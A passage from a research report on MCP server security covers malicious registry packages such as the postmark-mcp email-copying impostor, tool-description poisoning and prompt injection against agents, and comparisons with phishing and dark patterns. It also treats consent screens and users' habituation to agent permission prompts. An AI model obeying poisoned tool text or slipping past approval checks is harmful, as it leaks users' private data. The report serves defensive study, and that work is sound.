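*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, scanned 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. Zha and colleagues tested 150 reports from 100 servers in an isolated environment and confirmed 124. Nearly a third of all 27,123 reports involved tools that were harmless separately but dangerous in combination. The study assumes that the server's supplier is honest, so none of the reports is a finding of malice.

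Scanner errors can change these rates several-fold. Kraishan checked 42 alerts for command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the server's machine, and found that only 7 were genuine. Correcting for the false alarms reduced the estimated share of affected servers from 1.06% to 0.18%.

The table compares what each survey measured.

| Study | Sample | What counted | Manual check | Result |
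|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | 31,058 tools from four registries | Suspicious phrases and labels | Flagged descriptions; most were demonstrations | 18 servers |
| Hasan and colleagues | Dataset of 1,899 open-source servers | Alerts from mcp-scan | None reported with the rate | 5.5% of servers |
| VirusTotal | 17,845 GitHub projects | A model's judgement of intent | Some flagged projects; demonstrations and careless code among them | 7.9% of projects |
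| Kraishan | 14,353 servers in the official registry | Patterns for hidden instructions | No matches to check | 0 servers |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | 10,240 servers | Functions missing from the documents | None reported with the rate | 13.6% of servers |
| Shi and colleagues | 19,200 tools on 2,214 Python servers | Tool descriptions that conflict with the code | 400 tools; 192 of 200 flagged cases confirmed | 9.9% of tools, 35.0% of servers |
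| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 servers | Exploitable flaws | 150 reports; 124 confirmed | 27,123 reports |

None of these results shows what share of servers has been proven malicious. Proving malice requires evidence that a server does something harmful and that its supplier intended it, such as code that secretly sends data to the supplier's own address. Few of the surveys looked for such evidence. VirusTotal did, but found that its model could not reliably tell malice from incompetence.

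The rates also count every listing equally, even though a mismatch in an abandoned project affects few people and a malicious update to a popular server could affect thousands. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which supplied the data for Shi and colleagues, classified more than half of the projects in six marketplaces as low-value or abandoned.

### False alarms when malice is rare

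Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if it searches for something rare. Shi and colleagues' scanner is accurate. By their manual check, about 76 of its 1,907 alerts were false. About 14,800 tools had accurate descriptions, so the false-positive rate was about 0.5%.

Suppose a scanner for malicious servers were equally careful and also caught every real case. If 10 servers in a registry of 10,000 were malicious, the results would be:

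- malicious servers flagged: 10
- harmless servers flagged: 0.5% of 9,990, or about 50
- share of flagged servers that are malicious: 10 out of 60, or about 17%.

A survey that reported all 60 would put the share of malicious servers at 0.6%, six times the true figure in this example. The same false-positive rate has little effect on the study of mismatches, because about 1,830 genuine cases far outnumber the 76 false ones. A scanner's record on a common problem therefore doesn't reliably show how many of its alerts about a rare one will be correct.

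### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark sends emails on behalf of other companies' software. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, maintained an official MCP server on GitHub called postmark-mcp. The security company Koi reported that, in September 2025, another developer copied the code and published it under the same name on npm, a public repository of JavaScript packages. Koi, which discovered the fraud, called the copy the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

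Postmark confirmed that the package was an impersonation and that the company was not involved. It had not published its own server on npm before the incident, so an impostor could take the name, and users had no official package there to compare it with.

An MCP server's name on npm does not reliably show who maintains it. In their 2025 survey, Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in additions such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Most of these packages may be independent projects for the same service, but a user cannot tell from the name which, if any, is official.

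The package's early versions sent emails as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The copied emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

The harm came entirely from the code. *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, a report by Snyk, another security company, includes the full program. The program's argument descriptions are short and accurate ("Recipient email address", "Email subject"). They contain no instructions to the model and do not mention the extra copy.

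The server added the blind copy after receiving the tool call from the application, so a user who read every argument before approving the call would have seen the correct recipient and nothing suspicious. A model that resisted every poisoned description would also have sent the email, since it had no sign that anything was wrong.

Snyk dates the first version of postmark-mcp to 15 September 2025 and the last to 17 September. *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, also dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. The package was gone from npm by 25 September, so the malicious version was available for about eight days. Installed copies kept forwarding emails until users removed them. Koi says the developer deleted the package after its researchers asked for an explanation, and never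 gave them one.

Koi presents the case as a warning about tools that earn trust over months and then turn malicious. But the harmless phase lasted two days at most, so the borrowed name and working product probably did more to win users' trust than the package's record.

Koi estimates that the server stole 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It reports 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that 20% of these were in active use, or about 300 organizations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download figure is a measurement. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people used the server, and some were of the harmless versions. Koi, Snyk and Postmark give no count of confirmed victims.

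The registry surveys would probably have missed this package. A search for suspicious phrases would find nothing in its descriptions. Shi and colleagues' program looks for undeclared data transfers, but they applied it only to Python servers, and this one was written in JavaScript. Koi's software flagged the package because its behaviour changed between versions.

### Other malicious packages and researchers' demonstrations

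Checking the publisher would have exposed the false Postmark package, but it would not help against tampering with a genuine one. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* lists three malicious versions of an MCP server from Postman, an API-testing software company unrelated to Postmark. The record dates from November 2025 and refers to reports on Shai-Hulud, a wave of attacks that compromised prominent npm packages. The package carries Postman's prefix on npm, which suggests that attackers altered the real product and that users who chose the official server would have been exposed.

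OSV's 2026 record *MAL-2026-5481* lists both versions of the package mcp-server-postgres as malicious. The name suggests a connector for the PostgreSQL database. The name and the malware classification do not establish that the package imitated a particular server or stole anything, so this is weaker evidence of impersonation than the Postmark case.

These packages were publicly available, whereas the credential-collecting calculator, the altered WhatsApp server and the other 2025 demonstrations ran in researchers' own tests. It is easy to confuse the two in a survey, because researchers often publish their demonstrations on GitHub and registries then list them. Most of Li and Gao's 18 cases were demonstrations of this kind.

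### Private servers, removed packages and unnoticed thefts

The surveys cover public code, so they miss many servers. Companies run private servers for their own staff, and the operator of a remote server does not have to publish its code. Kraishan had to exclude a third of the official registry because no source code was available, and did not assume that those servers were safe. An internet scan cited in *Exposed by Design* (2026) returned about 21,000 results for MCP servers in May 2026, some of which may not be in any registry.

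The operator of a remote server can run code that differs from the published version or send a different tool description, and a survey of the code on GitHub will not detect this. The official registry stores no tool definitions, so it has no record of changes to them. It does record web addresses, and among 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan found 370 that had moved to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the registry cannot distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

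Surveys also miss packages that have already been removed. A yearly survey of npm would have found postmark-mcp only if it fell within a particular ten-day period. In Kraishan's data, 2,548 servers pointed to code repositories that no longer existed and can't be scanned now. Dead listings can still become dangerous. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links in four registries, and in 212 cases anyone could have registered the abandoned GitHub account name and put a new server at the old address. They tested only whether the names were available and did not check whether attackers had taken any.

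The most important gap is unnoticed theft. The false Postmark server delivered every email correctly, so its users had no reason to complain. A tool that requests slightly more than it needs would be even harder to detect. Databases such as OSV's track packages, so a fraudulent remote server or agent skill that isn't distributed as a package could cause harm without appearing in them.

Li and Gao, Kraishan, and Shi and colleagues also analysed tools rather than prompt templates, so their results do not show how many templates ask users for unnecessary information. If a user typed a diagnosis into a reminder template that did not need it, and the server then set the reminder as promised, neither the user nor a scanner looking for malicious code would detect anything unusual.

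## Comparison with phishing and dark patterns

Researchers have apparently not yet tested misleading template fields on people, but they have studied two older kinds of online deception. In phishing, a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts. A dark pattern is an interface design, often from the real company, that leads people to choices they would not otherwise make. Voice assistants are another precedent, since impostors could enter their add-on stores years before MCP existed.

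### Why false websites convince people

*Why Phishing Works* (Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, 2006) defines phishing as directing users to fraudulent websites. The University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training* gives a broader definition, in which criminals imitate legitimate organisations to steal sensitive information. Under this definition, a prompt template that imitates a bank would also be phishing.

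Dhamija and colleagues asked 22 university students and staff which of 19 websites, shown in random order, were real. Seven were real, nine were working copies of phishing sites from 2005, and three were phishing sites the researchers built using more advanced techniques. Participants judged 11.6 sites correctly on average, compared with the 9.5 expected from guessing.

The most convincing fake site copied a bank's homepage and replaced the w in its address with two v's. Twenty of the 22 participants (91%) thought it was real, including an account holder with expert knowledge of security. Most of them mentioned the page's content as a reason, and many reloaded the page to rewatch its animated video of a bear.

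The five participants who judged the sites only by what was on the page, without ever looking at the address, had the five lowest scores. A person choosing a prompt template is in much the same position unless the application adds information of its own.

Some participants also confused the page with the browser around it. At the time, browsers displayed a padlock in their own frame when a connection was encrypted, but anyone could put a picture of a padlock on a page, and some participants trusted the picture more than the real indicator. One fake site displayed a false browser frame with an address bar and deceived 18 of the 22 participants. An application that displays a server's verified identity beside text from the server could cause similar confusion.

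Fake sites may have been easier to recognise when they requested more information. Five of the 12 fake sites asked for a large amount of personal data. Adding up the results for each site shows that participants recognised these five in 73% of cases and the other seven in 39%. The requests may not explain the whole difference, since four of the five sites also had a string of numbers instead of a name in their address. But two participants said they would generally question a site only if it asked for more than a username and password. A prompt template with one unnecessary question would not trigger that suspicion.

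The participants knew some sites were fake, so they were probably more careful than in everyday life. Browsers have also changed a great deal since 2005. The study measured how well participants judged whether sites were real, not whether they would disclose information to them, although one participant did type her username and password into several sites to find out whether she had an account there.

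Other experiments varied trust signals directly. Dhamija and colleagues cite a study in which Jagatic and colleagues sent phishing emails to university students. The response rate was 72% when the email appeared to come from a friend and 16% when it came from an unknown address. This is better evidence about impersonation than the chatbot disclosure trial, which used no familiar names. *Deceit and Deception*, a larger user study, reports that endorsement logos made pages with deceptive addresses seem more authentic. That result supports what most participants in the mock-directory study said, that badges and ratings made them more trusting.

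### Training and the choice of pretext

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training helps people resist phishing at work. Over eight months in 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails. In four of the groups, employees who clicked on a link saw one of four kinds of training page. Those who clicked in the control group saw only an error message.

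Training reduced the share of people who clicked on phishing emails by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The email's pretext had a much larger effect: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. For the vacation email, the rate was 31.0% in the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% in the trained groups. By the end of the eight months, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

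Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. Those who completed an interactive session were later about 19% less likely to click than those who received one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, although completing a static training page brought no such benefit.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., 2021), an earlier 15-month trial with 14,000 employees, found that voluntary training after a click did not help and may even have done harm. In the trained group, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the untrained group.

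People who click on a phishing email do not always go on to disclose information. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns at a university, covering 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees clicked on 12.5% of the emails, but where the platform recorded whether they went on to submit credentials, they did so only 3.0% of the time. Similarly, a user who chooses a prompt template then sees its fields and can still stop.

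Hydari and colleagues also found that people who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for everyone else. They attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people. Many organisations try to find and train their most vulnerable employees, but the hospital trial suggests this approach has a limit, because hundreds of people who had avoided seven simulated emails clicked on the eighth.

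### Impostors in voice-assistant stores

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa has add-ons called "skills", which are third-party programs, unlike the written instructions that make up an agent skill. The developer's server receives the text of what the user says and returns the words that Alexa speaks. Since 2017, users have been able to open a skill by saying its name, without installing it first.

In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2018), Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues studied what happens when Alexa mishears a skill's name. They created 27 pairs of skills with names that Alexa tended to confuse, and played recordings of American speakers asking for one skill in each pair. In 25 pairs, Alexa opened the wrong skill at least once. Requests for "Coal" opened "Call" every time. The researchers ran the test in a developer environment, so the public could not reach the skills.

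Kumar and colleagues compare this with typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a misspelled web address and waits for people to mistype the real one. In typosquatting the user makes the mistake, whereas the Alexa user asks for the right skill and the assistant chooses the wrong one. The *MCPSecBench* tests showed that AI agents can make the same kind of mistake when they choose between tools with similar names.

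Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, tested impersonation with real users. Of the 156 Amazon and Google speaker owners they surveyed, 28% had opened a skill they did not want. Many people also add words such as "please" to a request, and Alexa could mistake these for part of a different skill's name.

The researchers then published four harmless skills with names close to that of a popular one for sleep sounds, and all four passed Amazon's review. A later version of the paper, *Dangerous Skills* (2019), reports that 2,699 people used the skills within a month. Some may have chosen them on purpose, but more than a fifth of the requests the skills could not recognise were for sounds that only the popular skill offered. The researchers designed the skills not to collect private information, so the result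 shows that impostors could reach people but not how much those people would have disclosed.

Users also relied on signals that a skill could fake, just as web users relied on a padlock that an impostor could put on a page. In the survey, 78% of people judged whether a skill had stopped mainly by what they heard, such as "Goodbye" or silence, rather than by the light on the device. A dishonest skill could therefore say goodbye and keep listening.

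Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, examined 90,194 skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries and found more weaknesses. They managed to publish skills under the names of Microsoft, Samsung and Ring, although Amazon stopped them from using Philips. They also published a trip-planning skill and changed it to ask for the user's phone number after Amazon had approved it. Amazon did not review the change because it affected only the program on the developer's server. Similarly, a supplier who changes an MCP tool's description after approval no longer provides what was reviewed.

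Alexa had a permission system for data such as names and phone numbers, but a skill could avoid it by asking the user for the data aloud. Lentzsch and colleagues found 169 working skills that collected such data without using the permission system, and about 60% of them had no privacy policy. Most of the 169 were probably harmless. An MCP server can similarly avoid the rules for elicitation by asking for data through the fields of a prompt template.

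The researchers found little evidence that attackers had exploited these weaknesses. Lentzsch and colleagues found 85 pairs of skills with confusingly similar names but no systematic abuse. Some developers had registered similar names for their own skills, probably so that Alexa would find them more easily. Kumar and colleagues found a skill about the band Phish that users could confuse with one about fish, but no clear evidence that anyone had copied a name on purpose. Amazon may have removed malicious skills before the researchers looked, or attackers may have had easier ways to make money. Searches of MCP registries have so far also found many opportunities for impersonation but few confirmed attacks.

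### Dark patterns and unnecessary questions

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines dark patterns as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, manipulate them or make it hard for them to express their preferences. Such interfaces can lead people to buy things they do not want or reveal information they would prefer to keep private. *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* (Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues) defines dark patterns by their effect on people, without mentioning what the designer knew. A form that misleads people by accident might therefore count as a dark pattern under the second definition but not the first.

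Dark patterns are common on shopping websites. In *Dark patterns in online shopping*, Mathur and colleagues searched more than 11,000 of these sites with an automated program and found almost 2,000 examples, which they sorted into seven categories.

Luguri and Strahilevitz measured how strongly dark patterns affect decisions. They told a representative sample of Americans that they now had an identity-theft protection plan, and randomly varied the steps required to decline it. Participants believed their money was at stake, but the researchers charged no one and explained the deception afterwards. Strahilevitz's slides for the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) give the results.

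| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, if people who dropped out count as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% |

The aggressive version raised acceptance from 11% to 42%, a factor of 3.8, although the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* says "more than four times". The difference between the last two columns implies that about one in eight people in the aggressive group dropped out, compared with about one in 25 in the mild group. A supplier who wants to avoid attention may therefore do better with mild pressure. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were among the most effective techniques, according to the Deceptive Patterns website's summary of Luguri and Strahilevitz's paper.

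The experiment involved buying a service, so the percentages do not apply to typing in a diagnosis. But the same techniques can increase disclosure. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) found in a field experiment on cookie banners that hiding the consent options behind an extra click had more effect than changing the banner's appearance.

The technique most relevant to prompt templates is making optional information look required. A server can mark each of a template's arguments as required or optional. Suppose the pharmacy server from the earlier example needs only the medicine's name and a time to set a reminder. If its template also marks the medical condition as required, many users will assume that the reminder cannot work without it. A description could create the same impression by saying that the service needs the condition, even if the field is marked optional.

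A description can also omit information users need. For example, a field might ask for a medical condition without explaining that the server uses it only to choose advertisements. Nothing in the description would be false, but users could not judge whether the benefit of answering was worth the loss of privacy. The chatbot trial's optional-form test did not measure how many people would have answered if the fields had looked compulsory.

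### Phishing, dark patterns and malicious descriptions compared

The table treats template fields and tool descriptions separately because they usually mislead different readers.

| | Phishing | Dark pattern | Misleading template field | Poisoned tool description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is misled | A person | A person | A person | The model, and sometimes the user through it |
| What is imitated | A trusted sender or website | Often nothing, because the provider is real | A trusted service, or a routine form | Ordinary documentation, or a trusted tool |
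| Who hands over the data | The user | The user | The user | The model, through a tool call |
| What the victim can inspect | The message, the page and its address | The page, though the designer may hide important choices | The title, description and fields | The call, if the application shows it; the user may never see the description |
| Whether the designer's intent matters | Yes, the deception is deliberate | Depends on the definition | For blame, but an honest mistake can cause the same disclosure | For blame, but a model can misread honest text too |

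### How far phishing explains the problem

Phishing is a good comparison for a template that imitates a trusted service. In both cases, an impostor uses a familiar name to ask a person for information, and the person can still refuse. The phishing studies suggest that many users would not notice the imitation, and that a believable reason for the request matters more than whether users have been trained.

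In one respect, a false template may be harder to detect than a false website. A user who doubts a website can check its address, but a template menu may show only the server's self-reported name, which would leave even a careful user with nothing to check.

A phisher can email any stranger, but a malicious template appears only to people who have connected the server that provides it. The attacker must first persuade users to install a malicious server or take over one they already use. After that, the template has the advantage of appearing inside an application the user trusts.

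The comparison is weaker for a poisoned tool description, which the user may never see. The model could be considered the victim of phishing, since it acts for the user and receives a false message, much like an employee who gives a company's password to a caller posing as the IT department. But employees differ in how easily they are deceived, whereas everyone who uses a particular model relies on the same one. Shaikh and Montaruli got mostly the same outcomes when they repeated their tests, so a text that deceives a model once may well deceive it for many users. A developer who trains the model to resist that text also protects all of them at once, and an employer has no equivalent way to protect its staff.

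### How far dark patterns explain it

A template that overstates what it needs is more like a dark pattern than phishing. The supplier may be who it claims to be, and the service may work. Checking the server's identity would not help the user, because the problem is what the template asks for and the reason given for asking.

This comparison also covers suppliers who would not consider themselves attackers. A company might want a date of birth for marketing but describe the field as necessary for "a better experience". Regulators can act against such a company. Luguri and Strahilevitz argue that many dark patterns appear to violate laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, and propose that settlements with the US Federal Trade Commission include audits for dark patterns. These measures depend on knowing who the company is, so they would do little about an anonymous impostor.

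Template suppliers also have less control over the screen than web designers do. The application draws the menu and the fields, so a server cannot shrink the cancel button or hide it behind another click. It can only set the wording and mark fields as required. This rules out some of the techniques that worked best in the experiments. The MCP Apps extension loosens these limits, and servers that use it could adopt many of the dark patterns that researchers have found on websites.

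Li and Xu's tests with ordinary tools showed that models can disclose too much even without this kind of pressure. Luguri and Strahilevitz explain dark patterns largely by people's cognitive biases, and it is unclear whether a model that fills in every available field has the same kind of bias.

### The case for a supply-chain problem

A software supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a component that they, or the makers of their software, obtained from someone else. The component then runs with whatever access the victims have given it. Tool poisoning fits this description in several ways.

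A tool description comes with a component from an outside supplier, and the application loads it automatically, as a program loads a code library. Few users read either. A malicious description exploits access that the user has already granted to other tools, such as email or files. A later update can replace a harmless description with a harmful one, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. One compromised component can affect everyone who has installed it.

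The known incidents also support this view. People who protect software supply chains would have found both the counterfeit Postmark server and the apparently altered Postman one familiar, although the harm in the Postmark case came from code, not a tool description.

The best argument for treating tool poisoning as a supply-chain problem rather than a kind of phishing is that it makes prevention mainly the job of application developers, registries and companies' security teams. They can see the tool description, and they decide which components to accept and when to accept a new version. Users often cannot see the description, so training them to recognise an attack is unlikely to help much. Training reduced clicks by only 1.7 percentage points even among hospital staff who could see the whole phishing email.

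The comparison has limits. Supply-chain checks can establish who published a component and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether the publisher is honest or the description is true. A dishonest supplier could publish a misleading description under its own name, never change it, and pass both checks.

Malicious code usually does the same thing on every machine that can run it, but a malicious description has an effect only if a model acts on it. In the July 2026 tests, Amazon Nova Pro followed malicious text about half the time and Claude Fable 5 almost never did. A security team could not label a description safe or dangerous in general, because that depends on the model and might change when the application switched to a new one.

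Operators of remote servers can also send descriptions that differ from the published ones, so the application would have to record the descriptions it receives.

For prompt templates, the supply-chain view explains how a malicious server reaches the user but not why the user answers its questions. A security team could confirm that the pharmacy template comes from the real pharmacy and has not changed since its last review, but someone would still have to decide whether a medicine reminder requires information about the user's diabetes.

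## Permission screens and informed consent

Applications often leave the user to decide what a server may access. The user approves a server when installing it, may have to approve a tool call before it runs, and chooses what to type into a template field. The protocol's principles require consent to all of this. The best-known test for valid consent comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

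### Four conditions for valid consent

A person's consent is one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing their personal data. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) states that valid consent requires "a clear affirmative act" that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent is freely given if the person could refuse without a penalty, and specific if it covers a stated purpose. The person must know who wants the data and why, and must actively agree, so silence does not count.

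A company may not need consent if it relies on another legal ground, as a shop does when it uses an address to deliver a parcel. The four conditions are still a good way to judge an approval screen, even when the law doesn't require the screen to meet them.

| Condition | Approving a server | Approving a tool call | Filling in a template field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely given | Usually, unless an employer requires the server | Usually, though refusing may stop the task | Yes if the field is optional; doubtful if the server demands data it does not need |
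| Specific | Rarely, because one approval covers many tools | Yes for one call; no for a rule that allows all similar calls | Covers one answer, but perhaps several purposes |
| Informed | Only as far as the directory or application describes the server | Only if the application shows the recipient and the full arguments | Depends on the server's own description |
| Unambiguous | Yes, if the user installs it deliberately | Yes, if the user approves that call | Shows that the user means to send the answer, but not that they accept further uses |

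Approving a server is the least specific of the three decisions. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user approved a tool with a harmless description, and that approval also covered the malicious description that replaced it. By the GDPR's standard, the user never consented to the second description.

The main difficulty with template fields is whether the user can refuse to fill them in. For instance, the pharmacy server may mark a medical condition field as required when the information is unnecessary. Utz and colleagues mention a similar case, an April 2019 complaint that IAB Europe, an advertising industry body, forced visitors to accept tracking before they could enter its website. The researchers say the GDPR does not allow this.

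### Android permissions and cookie banners

Android users faced a comparable decision in 2011. The last page before installation listed the permissions an app wanted, and the user could accept all of them or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and interviewed 25 others, watching them choose and install apps.

About 17% of people in both the survey and the interviews looked at the permissions, and 42% of the interviewees did not know that the page listed any. Even people who read a permission often misunderstood it. Only 3% of survey participants correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. Nine of the 25 interviewees correctly said whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge, which is no better than guessing. One who answered incorrectly had some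 experience as an Android developer.

Part of the difficulty was that a list of permissions shows only what an app can do. To know that an app could not send texts, a user had to know that sending texts required a separate permission and notice that it was not listed. A list of a server's tools has the same limitation.

Felt and colleagues recommended that warnings describe risks instead of technical resources, and that Android stop warning users about harmless permissions. They also suggested giving developers space to justify their requests. Google later redesigned the system to let people grant permissions individually, so the percentages apply to a screen that no longer exists.

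The design of a cookie banner strongly affects how people respond to it. Utz and colleagues examined 1,000 banners from popular EU websites in August 2018. About 86% gave visitors no way to refuse, and 57% used colour, hidden settings or ticked boxes to steer them towards accepting. The researchers then varied the banner on a German shopping website for 82,890 visitors. When it was in the bottom left corner, 37.1% of visitors clicked on it, compared with 2.9% when it was a bar at the top.

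In a version of the cookie banner that listed several purposes with every box unticked, fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed cookies for all of them. The rest included people who ignored the banner, and about 85% of the site's visitors normally left within ten seconds, so the figure doesn't measure how many people objected. It does show that very few people choose full tracking when it takes effort. In a follow-up survey, people commonly said they accepted because they believed the website would not work otherwise.

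Nouwens and colleagues found a similar effect in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), a study that included a field experiment with 40 people. Removing the refuse button from the first page of a consent banner raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Acceptance rates therefore depend on how the request is designed as well as on what people want.

### Genuine login pages and fraudulent programs

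When a user connects an email or document account through OAuth, the consent screen appears on the account provider's own login page. It shows which program is requesting access and what that program would be able to access, and the user can agree or refuse.

The web address of a permission screen shows who runs the account service but not who will receive the access. In consent phishing, a fraudster registers a program with the service and sends the victim to the service's real page. Because the address and login are genuine, neither checking the domain nor using a passkey, a login method that resists fake websites, helps. The user can judge the program only by what the screen shows, including a name the fraudster may have chosen.

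*Weaponize the MCP*, a personal blog post from November 2025, argues that MCP increases this risk. Some services make new connections easy by letting programs register automatically, without details of the company behind them. Fraudulent programs are then hard to trace, and attackers can easily replace them. The post recommends that services limit what automatically registered programs can access, and that their consent screens identify MCP connections and warn about misuse.

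The protocol's draft at the time had already added another way to register, in which a developer publishes a program's details at a web address. A service can then check or block the domain. According to the post, this makes fraud harder but does not prevent it, since a fraudster can own a domain too.

### Habituation

People respond less and less to something that happens repeatedly without consequences, an effect psychologists call habituation. Someone who has approved fifty harmless requests has learned that reading them makes no difference, and may approve the next one without reading it.

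Users who skip permission screens are not simply careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read, a user has to read for nearly three hours to find it. Felt and colleagues saw possible signs of habituation among their interviewees, three of whom said they used to look at permissions but had stopped. In the mock-directory study of MCP servers, nine of the 20 participants said much the same about warnings.

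AI agents can ask far more often than a phone does. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. In their illustrative example of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user for approval under the manual setting. They report that frequent requests lead some users to turn off the restrictions, write rules that approve almost everything, or approve commands they do not understand. (Their figure of about 99% approval is for an automated reviewer, not for people.)

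Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The company's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most requests are probably safe, and a careful user would approve them too, so a high rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading the prompts.

To test whether people notice dangerous permission requests, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most were recognisable as dangerous from the information available to the check.

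Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain this drop, but Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random time, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automated check. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that confirmation fatigue is real but would like more independent confirmation of how well the automated check resists malicious instructions.

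Many users reduce the number of permission requests themselves. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 previous sessions.

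Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have shifted from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. This can work well for programming, where people can test the result and often reverse a mistake. It would protect private data less well, because a user who interrupts after the agent has sent a medical diagnosis cannot get it back.

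### What MCP applications showed in November 2025

Habituation matters less if the screen does not show the important information in the first place. Besides trying their four attacks on seven MCP applications, Huang and colleagues rated three features of each application that bear on consent:

- static validation, meaning an automatic check of a tool's description before the tool can run
- how much of a call's arguments the user could see
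- whether the application warned about risks.

| Application and version | Static validation | Visibility of arguments | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop 0.14.4 | No | Partial | Yes |
| Claude Code 2.0.25 | No | Partial | Partial |
| Cline 3.34.0 | Partial | High | Yes |
| Continue 1.2.10 | No | Partial | Partial |
| Cursor 1.6.45 | No | Low | No |
| Gemini CLI 0.9.0 | Partial | Partial | Partial |
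| Langflow 1.7 | No | Low | Partial |

Even the two applications that did some static validation did not do it systematically. Cline and Claude's command-line program displayed tool descriptions on a settings page during set-up. When a tool ran, users typically could not see its full description and had to judge the call from the tool's name and any visible arguments.

Warnings varied with the type of attack. In the test with a disguised link to an attacker's site, Cursor displayed the link's label without the address and gave no warning. Continue also created the link, but showed the real address when the user hovered over it. Claude Desktop refused to create the link and explained why.

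These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and some are debatable. They rated Cline's display of arguments as high, a grade meant for applications that show every value prominently, even though users had to scroll sideways to read long values. Some of the warnings may have come from the model instead of the application. Huang and colleagues attribute Cline's warning about stolen files to the application's own pattern detection, but elsewhere they credit the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with blocking the same attack. If the model wrote the warning, Cline's users might not see one after switching to another model.

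*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026), a companion paper from the same group, covers the same tests, so it does not independently confirm their results. It adds that a user who approves changes in a batch may let through a single malicious command among many ordinary edits.

Developers have updated these applications since November 2025, and Claude Code no longer asks for manual approval by default on most plans. The tests also covered only tools, so they do not show how the seven applications present the fields of a prompt template or whether any of them warns users before they enter private data.

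What the user sees when approving a tool may differ from what the model receives.

### Can better requests make consent meaningful?

One view is that consent fails because applications ask badly and too often. Felt and colleagues' recommendations follow from this view, as do those of Huang and colleagues, who want applications to display full descriptions and arguments and to require confirmation for high-risk operations. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently do engage with some requests, especially when a request covers a whole piece of work and they have a view about how to do it. (They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, however, which is different from noticing a danger.)

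The opposing view is that most users could not judge these requests even if they read every word. The Android survey supports this view, because participants who were shown a permission and asked directly about it still answered only 21% of questions correctly. The study of paid testers also supports it, because about five in six approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when habituation should have been weakest. Asking less often might have improved on the 5% seen later, but the early result suggests it would not have been enough.

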